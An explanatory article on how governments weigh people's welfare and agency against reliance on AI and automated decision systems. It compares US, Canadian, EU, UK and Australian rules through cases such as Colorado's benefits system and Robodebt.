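# Putting human consequences and agency before reliance on AI in government

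## What it means to put people before reliance on AI in government

Government agencies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, owes tax, gets home care or may enter a country. Many of the rules and handbooks on this practice put the effect of a decision on people, and people's power over that decision, before the use of an automated system. Agencies adopt these systems for good reasons, chiefly speed, lower cost and more uniform decisions. The priority given to people matters when those gains conflict with the interests of the people affected.

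An *affected person* is anyone whose money, services, liberty or legal position a government decision changes. An *official* is the public employee who makes, reviews or signs the decision. *Human consequences* are the decision's effects on affected persons, including the harm a wrong decision causes, such as a stopped benefit and the missed rent that follows. *Reliance* means acting on an AI system's output without forming an independent judgment. An official who reads a fraud score and signs without checking the file has relied on the system. Checking the file and then agreeing with the score would count as using the system without relying on it.

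*Human agency* is the power to influence, refuse, change or contest a decision. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a human rights treaty that countries outside Europe may also join. Its explanatory report divides human agency into agency proper, the "capacity to form an opinion and act on it", and influence, people's "capacity to affect decisions made on their behalf". Public administration needs both, and three groups hold them in different ways.

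Affected persons have agency when they can present their case, learn of a decision and appeal against it. They can lose that agency before any decision is made. In *Technological Due Process*, the legal scholar Citron (2008) describes Florida's online benefits system, whose 2005 application form had no menu option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. Officials lost agency too, because the website was the only way to apply and no eligibility worker could overrule the menu. Citron also found that eligibility workers in Colorado typed fictitious data into their benefits system to get around its errors, which suggests that they knew the right answer but had no proper way to give it.

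The public exercises agency earlier, when deciding whether government should use a system and on what terms, partly through elections and parliamentary debate. Wong (2025), in *UK Government going full steam ahead with AI*, argues for more direct methods, such as people's panels and design workshops that include those whom AI harms most. Giving one group agency does not necessarily give it to another. For example, a claimant who never learns that a fraud score exists has no agency, even if an official can overrule the score.

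### Kinds of decision and kinds of system

An *automated decision* is one that a system makes with no meaningful human involvement. In an *AI-assisted decision*, an official decides with the help of a system's score, ranking, summary or recommendation. Citron gives American examples of each. Software matches schoolchildren's names against lists of families on benefits and enrols the matching children for free lunches without an official's involvement. Colorado, Texas and California had systems that recommended whether a person qualified for benefits and for how much, and an eligibility worker issued the final decision.

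Human involvement in a decision is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information and time to reach a different result. Some arrangements that look assisted on paper fail that test. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes Dutch student-grant officers of the early 1980s who were formally responsible for every application but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed, so the decisions were automated. A right of appeal does not turn an automated decision into an assisted one, because people who never appeal get only the machine's answer.

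Systems also differ in where their rules come from. A *rules-based system* applies rules that people wrote, such as refusing a claim if income exceeds a set figure. A learned system derives patterns from past data, so no one wrote the rule by which it marks a claim as suspicious. A lawyer can find mistakes in a written rule by comparing it with the statute. To find them in a learned system, a reviewer mostly has to test the results, group by group.

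The definition of AI also affects which tools the law covers. The Council of Europe's explanatory report contrasts AI with "simpler traditional software systems based on the rules defined solely by natural persons". Yet simple software can do great damage, as it did in Colorado and in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised false welfare debts by averaging people's incomes. An agency that asks only whether a tool counts as AI will miss some of the most dangerous tools, even though a family that loses its food money loses the same amount whether or not the tool is AI.

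### From the caseworker to the system designer

Laws rarely dictate every decision, and discretion is the choice they leave open. In *Regulatory discretion*, Schmidt and Scott (2021) note that it strains the rule of law by moving decisions from legislators to departments and front-line staff, and by risking unequal treatment of similar cases.

Bovens and Zouridis traced how computers changed that discretion in two Dutch agencies. Student grants once depended on officials who knew many of their applicants and judged each case, sometimes humanely and sometimes appallingly. A girl could receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, and each time it automated a step, it had to standardise the one before. After a new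 law in 1986, the computer decided applications without input from officials, and a person looked at the file only if the student objected.

Speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge could weigh the circumstances. Then cameras, a central collection agency and fixed penalties replaced this process. A driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might once have won a reduction, but the law no longer permitted one, and the agency had no one equipped to grant it.

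Bovens and Zouridis call the end state a "system-level bureaucracy". Their central claim is that discretion survives in it but moves from caseworkers to the designers, lawyers and IT staff who choose how to define vague terms and which databases to link. Each choice binds thousands of cases at once. For instance, the designers of the Dutch student-grant system built their interpretation of the travel-expense rules into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected that interpretation. Politicians approved the budgets and amendments without ever explicitly debating whether the transformation was desirable, so the public lost some agency along with the caseworkers.

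The two agencies in the 2002 paper applied written rules. In a later chapter, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extend the argument to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions. Designers in these organisations exercise discretion less directly, by choosing the training data, what to predict and the score at which a case gets attention.

Citron reaches a similar diagnosis from American law. Agencies there must publish general rules and hear comments on them, and must give a person notice and a hearing when deciding that person's case. Automated systems merge the two procedures and, she argues, follow the safeguards of neither: "Code, not rules, determines the outcomes of adjudications." Programmers rarely intend this. One food stamp rule limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further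 exceptions. A programmer who codes the three-month limit but leaves out the exceptions has made new policy that no one voted on.

Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer based on income limits that were not in any law. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. People who received a wrong decision could not easily tell whether the system had their facts wrong or the law wrong, so they did not know what to argue on appeal. Citron adds that a less catastrophic failure might have stayed hidden.

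### Why government is a special case

Careless companies lose customers to competitors at least some of the time, because someone who dislikes a bank's lending software can try another bank. Florida's welfare office had no competitors, so the relatives shut out by the state's online form had no other office to apply to.

The government can also compel people. A US federal system matches databases to find parents who owe child support, and the law requires state agencies to act quickly on the matches. Citron reports that some people the system misidentified had their wages docked and their credit damaged before they received any notice.

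Officials also need a legal ground for what they do. In the continental European tradition, according to Bovens and Zouridis, an administrative act must rest on a law, the law must supply a standard for the act's content, and the administration must apply that law. American due process adds a duty owed to the individual, which a passage excerpted by The Living Library defines as "notice of, and a chance to object to, those decisions". A high risk score by itself meets none of these requirements. It may be a good reason to open a file, but it gives the affected person nothing to answer. The state also keeps its duty when a contractor builds the tool. The Council of Europe reads its treaty as covering private firms that act for public authorities under contract.

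The same features are also the best argument for automation. The state has a legal duty to treat people equally, and human officials often breach it. Bovens and Zouridis readily acknowledge this, and note that their expert system is blind and "will not look out the window" to see who came by car.

### Three readings of "prioritise"

An official can understand a duty to "prioritise" people in three ways. It can set an absolute limit, which no saving can outweigh. It can place a burden of proof on the agency that wants to automate. Or it can give harm to people more weight in an otherwise ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. A hypothetical case shows how much these readings differ.

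An agency pays a housing allowance to 100,000 people and reviews each of them once a year. A vendor offers a system that would do the reviews and stop payments by itself. Recipients could appeal afterwards. Wrongly stopping an allowance costs the recipient £2,000, and wrongly continuing one costs the agency the same amount.

| Per year | Caseworkers | Proposed system |
|---|---|---|
| People who wrongly lose the allowance | 2,000 | 2,500 |
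| People who wrongly keep it | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Staff cost | current level | £4 million less |

The agency would save £10 million, made up of £6 million in overpayments and £4 million in staff costs. Another 500 people would wrongly lose £2,000 each, or £1 million in total. A comparison of these totals alone would strongly favour using the system.

With a heavier weight, the agency multiplies the £1 million, because losing rent money harms a poor household by more than the amount lost. At a weight of five, the harm counts as £5 million and the answer is still yes. Above ten, it becomes no. Diamond and Luthra similarly argue, in Civil Service World's *Industry 5.0*, that government should judge AI by the total human effort needed to secure, say, a benefit or a fair tax bill, and not just by departmental running costs. Weighting is attractive because it counts every effect, including the good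 that automation does. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the multiplier, and that person usually knows which answer the minister would like.

American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by a cost-benefit test of their own, from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Citron's sharper objection is that she thinks this test fails when decisions are automated. Finding a software fault has a high fixed cost, while the benefit of correcting it builds up across many cases, so weighing one case at a time misses most of the benefit. If an expert charged the invented agency £50,000 to trace one faulty rule, no single claimant with £2,000 at stake could justify the expense, though the rule might have cost 500 people £1 million between them.

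Under a burden of proof, the agency would tell the vendor "not yet". Suppose the figures in the right-hand column come from the vendor's own trial on old files. The agency would have to show that they hold for its present recipients, and that no safer design, such as one that flags probable overpayments for a caseworker to check, would achieve most of the gain. Until then, the caseworkers would continue as before. Calo and Citron come close to this position in *The Automated Administrative State*. They reject a ban on technology and want agencies to adopt tools "only when they enhance, rather than undermine, the underpinnings of agency legitimacy". The difficulty is that the existing arrangement doesn't have to meet the same burden, since nobody ever asked the caseworkers to justify their 2,000 wrongful stops.

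An absolute limit, such as a rule that nobody may lose a subsistence payment before an official has considered the case and heard the recipient, would rule out the proposed system even if it saved £100 million. The agency could still let the system renew payments automatically, since a renewal takes nothing away. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (Pasquale, 2021) defends limits of this type, arguing that vulnerable people should not be induced to trade away basic rights, even where a utilitarian calculation projects that they would be "better off". Such a limit is deliberately hard to weaken, so it has to be narrow. A rule that required a hearing before every address change would bring the agency to a halt.

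### How the official texts word the priority

Each of the main texts leaves room for more than one reading of this principle. The OECD's *AI principles*, a non-binding standard from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, call for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". They also ask that people harmed by a system be able to challenge its output, and that operators be able to override or retire a system that risks undue harm. Before the 2024 revision, the phrase was "human determination", according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The older wording suggested that a human makes the final decision. The current wording is looser, because an agency could claim to have a capacity for oversight without ever using it.

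The Council of Europe's convention seems to treat human dignity and autonomy both as a limit and as something to be weighed. It obliges states to adopt "measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy", but its first article makes all such measures "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and probable the harm is.

The UK Government's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* shows the mixture best. In it, the government declares that "technology must serve people" and asks for "meaningful human control at the right stages". Where legal rights are at stake, it limits AI to supporting a decision that a human makes. (This limit relies on a data protection rule that the UK has since changed.) It also sets something like a burden of proof by telling teams to focus on uses where only AI will work or where it offers "significant advantages over existing techniques". Elsewhere,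 it tells them to consider "if the benefits outweigh the risks". A civil servant could therefore cite the playbook for all three answers to the vendor.

That need not be a defect, because an agency can keep absolute limits for a few grave decisions, demand proof before other high-impact uses and weigh costs for the rest. But it has to say which decisions belong in each group before the business case arrives, because afterwards officials will sort them according to the £10 million.

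### When consequence and agency conflict

So far the proposed system has been worse for affected people on both counts. If it instead wrongly stopped 500 payments a year, compared with 2,000 by caseworkers, 1,500 more people a year would keep money the law gives them. But if the agency also forbade officials to override the system, arguing that overrides would bring back the old errors, no official could change the decision for the other 500.

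The consequences for people are a reason to follow the system, but human agency is a reason to allow overrides, so putting people first does not settle the matter. Australia had a dispute over this kind of control in its aged care assessment tool in 2025 and 2026. There is a serious case for forbidding overrides. Discretion led to the smaller grant for the girl who could sew. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily, so adding a human to a good system can make the results worse.

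However, an error rate describes a population, and each person is legally owed an answer in their own case. Bovens and Zouridis warn that rigidity creates a new arbitrariness, because a system that treats everyone alike ignores the circumstances that make one case different. The 500 figure is also only as good as the means of discovering errors, which include people who can contest decisions and officials who can correct them. Without these people, the measured error rate may fall because nobody is reporting errors.

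Bovens and Zouridis propose a hardship clause, which lets citizens raise circumstances the algorithm does not account for or challenge a plainly unjust result. They also propose having panels of users help refine the system and putting the decision trees online so that citizens can check them. The clause gives the affected person control in unusual cases and leaves routine ones alone, so it need not expose every case to an official's prejudices again. It depends on the person knowing that a decision was made and what it was based on, and on an official having the power to change it.

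## Which rules apply and how binding they are

An agency can adopt a hardship clause or publish its decision trees even if no law requires it. Its legal duties to affected people depend on the country, the kind of software and how much of the decision the software makes. The same system can carry heavy duties in Canada's federal government and none in the U.S. federal government. To identify an agency's duties, a planner has to check whether a rule binds the agency, whether the software meets the rule's definition, whether the software's role in the decision triggers any duties, and whether an exemption removes them.

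### Who makes the rules and whom they bind

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets requirements for all US federal departments and agencies, including independent regulators. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, and officials usually cite his memorandum by its number, M-25-21. It also covers AI that contractors supply or operate for an agency. Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses met its minimum practices. The memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a claimant who discovers a breach would have to sue under some other law. It does not apply to state governments, so it would not have covered Colorado's benefits system.

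Canada's equivalent is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which has applied to new systems since April 2020. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that manages federal administration. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the directive has been amended three times, most recently on 24 June 2025, to strengthen transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring. The directive is government policy, not a statute. Under its 2023 text, a breach could lead to any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Board considers appropriate, so the government that runs the systems also enforces the directive. About 97 federal institutions must comply, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

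The European Union has two relevant laws, and a system can fall under both. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for a list of high-risk uses, including deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and helping to examine asylum claims. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, whatever software processes it. Article 22 of the GDPR, which the law firm Hogan Lovells describes as "a default prohibition on solely automated decision-making", covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will normally need such a law.

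Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, most high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The Act allowed until 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities already had. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the digital omnibus, to postpone the 2026 date to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as benefits and migration. Many guides predate the omnibus, so agencies should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act.

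The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and later rewrote its rules on automated decision-making. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22, the basis for the UK playbook's statement that AI may only support decisions about legal rights. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles are not retroactive, so Article 22 still applies to a dispute about a decision made in January 2026.

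UK agencies may fully automate many significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists these safeguards and adds that the Secretary of State can specify which decisions count as significant and vary the safeguards by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament. Strict limits remain for special category data, which includes health information, so decisions about disability benefits are much harder to automate than decisions about parking permits.

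Australia and New Zealand rely mostly on policy. Australian federal agencies follow an AI-use policy from the government's Digital Transformation Agency, while separate statutes authorise some agencies to let computers make certain decisions. An Australian planner therefore has to start with the statute that governs the programme. New Zealand agencies voluntarily sign the Algorithm Charter, launched in 2020, and apply it according to their own rating of the risk.

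| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers its duties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US M-25-21 | Federal agencies | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Binding instruction to agencies; no rights for the public |
| Canada's directive | About 97 federal institutions | A system makes or supports an administrative decision | Binding government policy |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI, public and private | The use is on the high-risk list | Legislation, with national regulators |
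| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | A significant decision rests solely on automated processing | Legislation; individuals can complain and sue |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Legislation; individuals can complain and sue |
| Australia | Federal agencies | Depends on the policy and on each programme's statute | Mostly policy; no general statute |
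| New Zealand | Agencies that sign the charter | The agency's own risk rating | Voluntary commitment |

### What triggers the duties

Suppose the hypothetical housing agency drops its plan to let software stop payments by itself. Instead, it buys a machine-learning system that scores how likely each recipient is to have been overpaid, and a caseworker decides whether to stop the allowance. Whether the caseworker's involvement changes the agency's duties depends on what triggers each duty.

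M-25-21 applies its minimum practices to AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, housing or access to government services. A use can qualify with or without human oversight, so agencies have no reason to hire a token reviewer to avoid the practices. But the memorandum does not define "principal basis", so they may be tempted to describe an AI score as one input among several. A manager could add two more boxes to the caseworkers' form and call the score a minor factor, even if caseworkers follow it 95% of the time.

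Vought limits this manoeuvre by listing fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. They include benefit eligibility, the detection of benefit fraud and risk assessments of people seeking to enter the country. An official who thinks that a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer. The agency must then publish a summary, as far as the law allows, so outsiders can find out that it has decided the rules do not apply.

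Canada's directive applies much more widely. It covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, at any point in the process. The Government of Canada gives as examples a fraud probability, a recommendation to approve a claim, a summary that an officer reads before deciding, and a chatbot that suggests a course of action to officers. The directive would still apply if the housing agency added a reviewer or gave the score less weight.

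The Canadian incentive arises later, when the department fills in a questionnaire that produces a risk score. The score determines how demanding the department's duties are, and planned safeguards can lower the score. Friedler and Selbst, a computer scientist and a law professor, observe in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) that such a score encourages departments to trade one kind of risk or safeguard against another. Scoring may persuade a department to add safeguards it would otherwise have skipped. It also rewards a department for rating itself generously, although Canada requires departments to publish the assessment, which gives critics something to check.

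The EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. Its high-risk list includes tools for judging benefit eligibility, whether they make the decision or only advise on it. The Act exempts tools that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, which gives suppliers a reason to describe their products that way. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, and an overpayment score of this kind would almost certainly count as profiling.

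### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The caseworker's role matters most under the UK rules. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* sets out three conditions for them to apply: the system must make a decision about a person, the decision must be significant, and it must be solely automated. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". In judging this, an agency must consider, among other things, how far it reaches the decision through profiling. The statute gives little more detail, though ministers may make regulations on which arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

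The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on fuller guidance on 31 March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft requires a human reviewer to have real authority, understand the basis of the system's output and be able to challenge or override it. Rubber-stamping does not qualify. The Dutch student-grant officers who just pressed a button would have failed this test. It is less clear whether a caseworker with full authority but only ninety seconds per file would pass.

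A more binding text should follow, because regulations in force from 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), Burges Salmon expected the code by the end of the year.

If the caseworker's involvement is meaningful, none of the specific safeguards in the new articles applies, not even the duty to tell recipients about the automated process. General data protection duties and ordinary rights of appeal remain. An agency that pays for proper reviewers therefore has lighter duties, which is reasonable if those reviewers catch the system's mistakes. But an agency that pays for nominal reviewers has a strong incentive to claim the same treatment, and a recipient who has never heard of the score will struggle to dispute that claim.

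Article 22 of the EU's GDPR creates a similar incentive, with more at stake, because an agency that wrongly treats an automated decision as a human one may be breaking a ban. The EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to evade in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on that score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. By the same reasoning, a housing agency could not rely on its caseworkers' signatures if they nearly always followed the score.

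Three versions of the housing system show how the triggers classify the same service differently. The table assumes that each rule binds the agency and that no exemption applies.

| Rule | Learned system stops payments itself | Learned system scores, caseworker decides | Hand-written rules stop payments automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| US M-25-21 | Covered | Covered if the score is a principal basis | Not covered |
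| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered | Covered, unless the rules only apply clear legal criteria |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Generally not covered |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Banned unless an exception applies | Outside the ban if the caseworker really decides | Banned unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Specific safeguards apply | No specific safeguards if involvement is meaningful | Specific safeguards apply |

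### Software that only follows written rules

The most serious gap, shown in the right-hand column, is that M-25-21 excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Friedler and Selbst point out that the definition covers basic statistical models such as logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a handful of weighted factors. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses models of this kind to rank patients by risk. A program with thousands of hand-written rules is therefore excluded, even though a short formula is covered if a computer derived its weights from data.

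A scheme like Robodebt would fall under the exclusion, because people chose its income-averaging rule and the software only applied it. An American federal agency could therefore run a copy of it without triggering any of the memorandum's duties. The agency would still have to obey welfare law and due process, but Australia already had protections of that kind, and it took a royal commission, which reported in 2023, to establish in full what had gone wrong.

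Canada's directive would probably have covered Robodebt. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers, and it lists rules-based systems as an example. But the scope guide excludes software that automates calculations or applies straightforward criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18, and a department could have argued that Robodebt was excluded because averaging is a calculation. The better argument is that the scheme replaced an official's judgment about what a person had earned in a given period, and that no statute required the agency to determine this by averaging.

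An agency that has misread the law may wrongly rely on this exclusion, because it will believe that its software applies the law straightforwardly. A team that mistook Colorado's invented Medicaid limits for the statute, for example, would have seen nothing to assess. The exclusion is safest when someone outside the project team has compared the code with the statute.

The European data protection rules do not depend on a definition of AI, so they avoid the problem. If software following hand-written rules stops a person's allowance without meaningful human involvement, Article 22 or its UK replacement applies just as it would to a machine-learning system. The EU AI Act has a gap similar to the American one, because its definition depends on a system's ability to infer and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules set by people.

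### Exemptions for pilots, security bodies and old systems

If the housing agency tried its system for six months on 2,000 recipients, the pilot could be exempt from M-25-21's minimum practices. It must be limited in scale and duration, although Vought gives no figure for either. The Chief AI Officer must certify the pilot, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. People should be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency should still apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

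Canada exempts experiments, such as tests on sample data, only until their output contributes to decisions about real clients. The directive then applies in full. The American approach has some merit, since requiring a full assessment before every small trial could discourage agencies from testing at all. But wrongly losing £2,000 harms a recipient as much during a pilot as after launch, and the Canadian rule applies in both cases.

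Security exemptions are broader and more similar across jurisdictions. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from the high-impact practices, though it encourages them to comply. Canada also leaves national security systems outside its directive, but asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to meet every requirement that would not endanger security. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and UK law has separate data protection regimes for policing and the intelligence services. In civil administration, these exemptions matter most for immigration, where a screening tool may be part of what the government classes as a national security system.

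Some bodies are excluded for reasons other than secrecy. Canada's directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, because the agency's founding statute puts it outside the directive's scope. This is a large omission, since the agency collects income tax and pays the country's main child benefit. The directive also does not cover Parliament's watchdogs, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

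Whether a rule applies can also depend on a system's age. M-25-21 applies to both new and existing AI. Canada's directive applies to systems from before April 2020 only once a department significantly modifies them, for instance by using them for a different service or client group. Routine maintenance does not count, nor does retraining that leaves the system's analytical capabilities much the same. A department with an older system therefore has a reason to avoid significant changes, which may be the worst choice for the people the system affects. A Canadian department that wants an exception from a requirement must apply to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board and explain why it cannot comply.

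### What survived from the 2024 US memorandum

OMB can rewrite its own memoranda. In April 2025, it replaced the Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum with M-25-21. Friedler and Selbst compared the two and found more continuity than the politics would suggest. The definition of AI is the same. Agencies must still appoint Chief AI Officers, publish inventories of their AI uses, test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. They must also still stop using a system that falls short of the minimum practices. Friedler worked on the 2024 memorandum while in government, so she has some stake in its legacy, but both texts are public and the overlap is easy to check.

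The 2025 memorandum drops two duties that matter a good deal for human agency. The 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-enabled decision and to maintain ways for people to opt out. The 2025 memorandum keeps a right, "when appropriate", to timely human review and a chance to appeal. An affected person may therefore be able to appeal a decision even though the memorandum does not require the agency to tell them that AI contributed to it.

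Friedler and Selbst also describe a retreat on discrimination. The words "equity" and "bias" are gone, and the duty to reduce harmful disparities has narrowed to a concern with unlawful discrimination. The administration has also rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking rule can discriminate through its effects. Machine learning systems seldom contain an explicit instruction to treat a group worse, so discrimination usually shows up in their effects. The new list of presumed high-impact uses also omits voting infrastructure and a range of educational uses, such as detecting cheating and deciding eligibility for student aid. These uses can still qualify under the general definition, but an agency no longer presumes that they do.

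One deletion concerns the burden of proof on an agency that wants to automate. The 2024 text expected an agency that could not quantify a system's benefits to show by other means that AI was better suited to the task than alternative strategies. Under the 2025 text, the agency compares the expected benefit with its existing processes. A poor system can pass that comparison if the present service is worse, even when a better form or ten more caseworkers would work better than either. Friedler and Selbst are unsure whether OMB meant to change the substance or only wanted a shorter document, since the new memorandum is about 9,700 words long, down from about 14,700.

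They attribute the continuity to both memoranda being "intermediate instruments", meaning rules that stand between broad principles, such as those of the OECD, and the daily practice of particular agencies. The 2024 inventory listed more than two thousand federal uses of AI, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. OMB could not write a policy for each, and a principle such as "be accountable" would not tell agency heads what to do. An intermediate instrument has to be specific enough for an agency to follow and for OMB to check, yet general enough to cover such different uses. Any new administration would need such an instrument, so it had good reason to keep most of the existing one. Canada's questionnaire serves the same purpose by a different method.

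The argument is persuasive about why such documents exist, but one change of president is weak evidence that they last. Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that some of the continuity surely came from officials who served in more than one administration and did not want to repeat the work. Two statutes, passed in 2020 and 2022, also require OMB to issue guidance on AI, so the office could change the guidance but not go without any.

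The need for generality also has a drawback. Because OMB lacks expertise in medicine, housing and most other fields where agencies use AI, its requirements mainly concern procedure. OMB can confirm that an agency wrote an impact assessment and someone signed it, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the agency gave enough weight to the people who would lose their rent money.

### Australia's unfinished legislation

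Australia's Robodebt royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor them. According to the independent MP Kate Chaney, whose speech to parliament appears in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the government accepted both recommendations but has not put them into effect.

People affected by automated decisions in Australia often cannot tell that the limited existing rules apply to them. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a check of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none published a policy on how. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported these figures in July 2026, along with the news that the government had asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework to regulate automated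 decisions in federal agencies. The Medical Republic later wrote that the government had still not committed to safeguards. Both accounts may be accurate, because the government can plan to develop a framework without committing to particular duties.

Other legislation has moved towards more automation. A government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, would let computers make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews, the term covers exercising discretion and making evaluative judgments, the parts of a decision that most legal systems have been slowest to automate. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill lacked adequate safeguards against unlawful decisions and would make automated decisions harder to review. Separately, a dispute over an aged care tool that assessors could not override led senators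 to pass their own bill.

Kate Chaney MP introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. Her policy paper from March, *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, had called for a mandatory framework with minimal compliance requirements that vary with risk. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she describes the bill as a single standard for the whole of government, with openness about where agencies automate, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. She also reports that more than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but the consultation centred on her own constituency, so that figure is weak evidence of how Australians in general feel.

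The parliamentary tracker OPAX has a machine-written summary of the bill, which anyone relying on it should check against the bill itself. According to the summary, the bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. It would require risk assessments and explanations, create a public register of systems and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman the power to audit them. It would regulate automation that other statutes authorise, without authorising any itself. Its general bar on automating discretion is at odds with the disability bill, and parliament would have to decide which prevails if it passed both.

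In late November 2026, OPAX showed no progress on Chaney's bill since she introduced it. The governing Labor Party has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill cannot pass there without government votes.

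## Deciding whether a task should use AI at all

Most of the duties in these rules apply once an agency has a system in mind, but the agency first has to decide whether to use AI at all. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) found many frameworks for using AI responsibly but very little guidance on that decision.

An agency can decide in five steps whether a task should use AI. It states the problem, confirms its legal authority, asks whether the task needs discretion, compares AI with simpler fixes and with the current process, and decides who must approve the choice. The early steps take little work, and if the answer at any of them is a clear "no", the agency can skip the rest.

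### From the problem to the comparison

A problem statement describes what goes wrong and for whom, without mentioning AI. "We need a fraud model" fails because it describes a purchase. Suppose the hypothetical housing agency finds that most of the 4,000 people a year who wrongly keep their allowance had a pay rise and reported it late. A text message might fix that. McNeese, a speaker in the National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025), also starts with the problem, then asks whether AI is feasible and how it would change existing work. An agency chooses a type of AI and decides whether to build or buy it only after these steps.

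Legal authority comes next, because an accurate system can still be unlawful. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, says in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express authority from Parliament to make a decision under legislation. It also expects the statute to make a particular office-holder, such as the agency head, ultimately responsible for the system's decisions. Software that only advises an official generally needs no such authority. In either case, a lawyer has to check the rule the software will apply as well as the power to automate, because a statute that lets a computer decide does not make every method of deciding lawful.

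A task needs discretion when two careful officials could read the same file and lawfully reach different answers. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, give the example of a benefit for citizens. If the law pays everyone listed as a citizen in a database, a computer can check the list at least as accurately as a clerk. If it pays only those citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, an official has to judge who is at risk. OPC's examples include deciding whether a person has made reasonable efforts or is fit to hold a licence. It warns that software may "fetter" such a power by applying fixed criteria to cases that officials must decide on their merits. An agency can often split the task, with the computer confirming citizenship and an official judging the risk of poverty.

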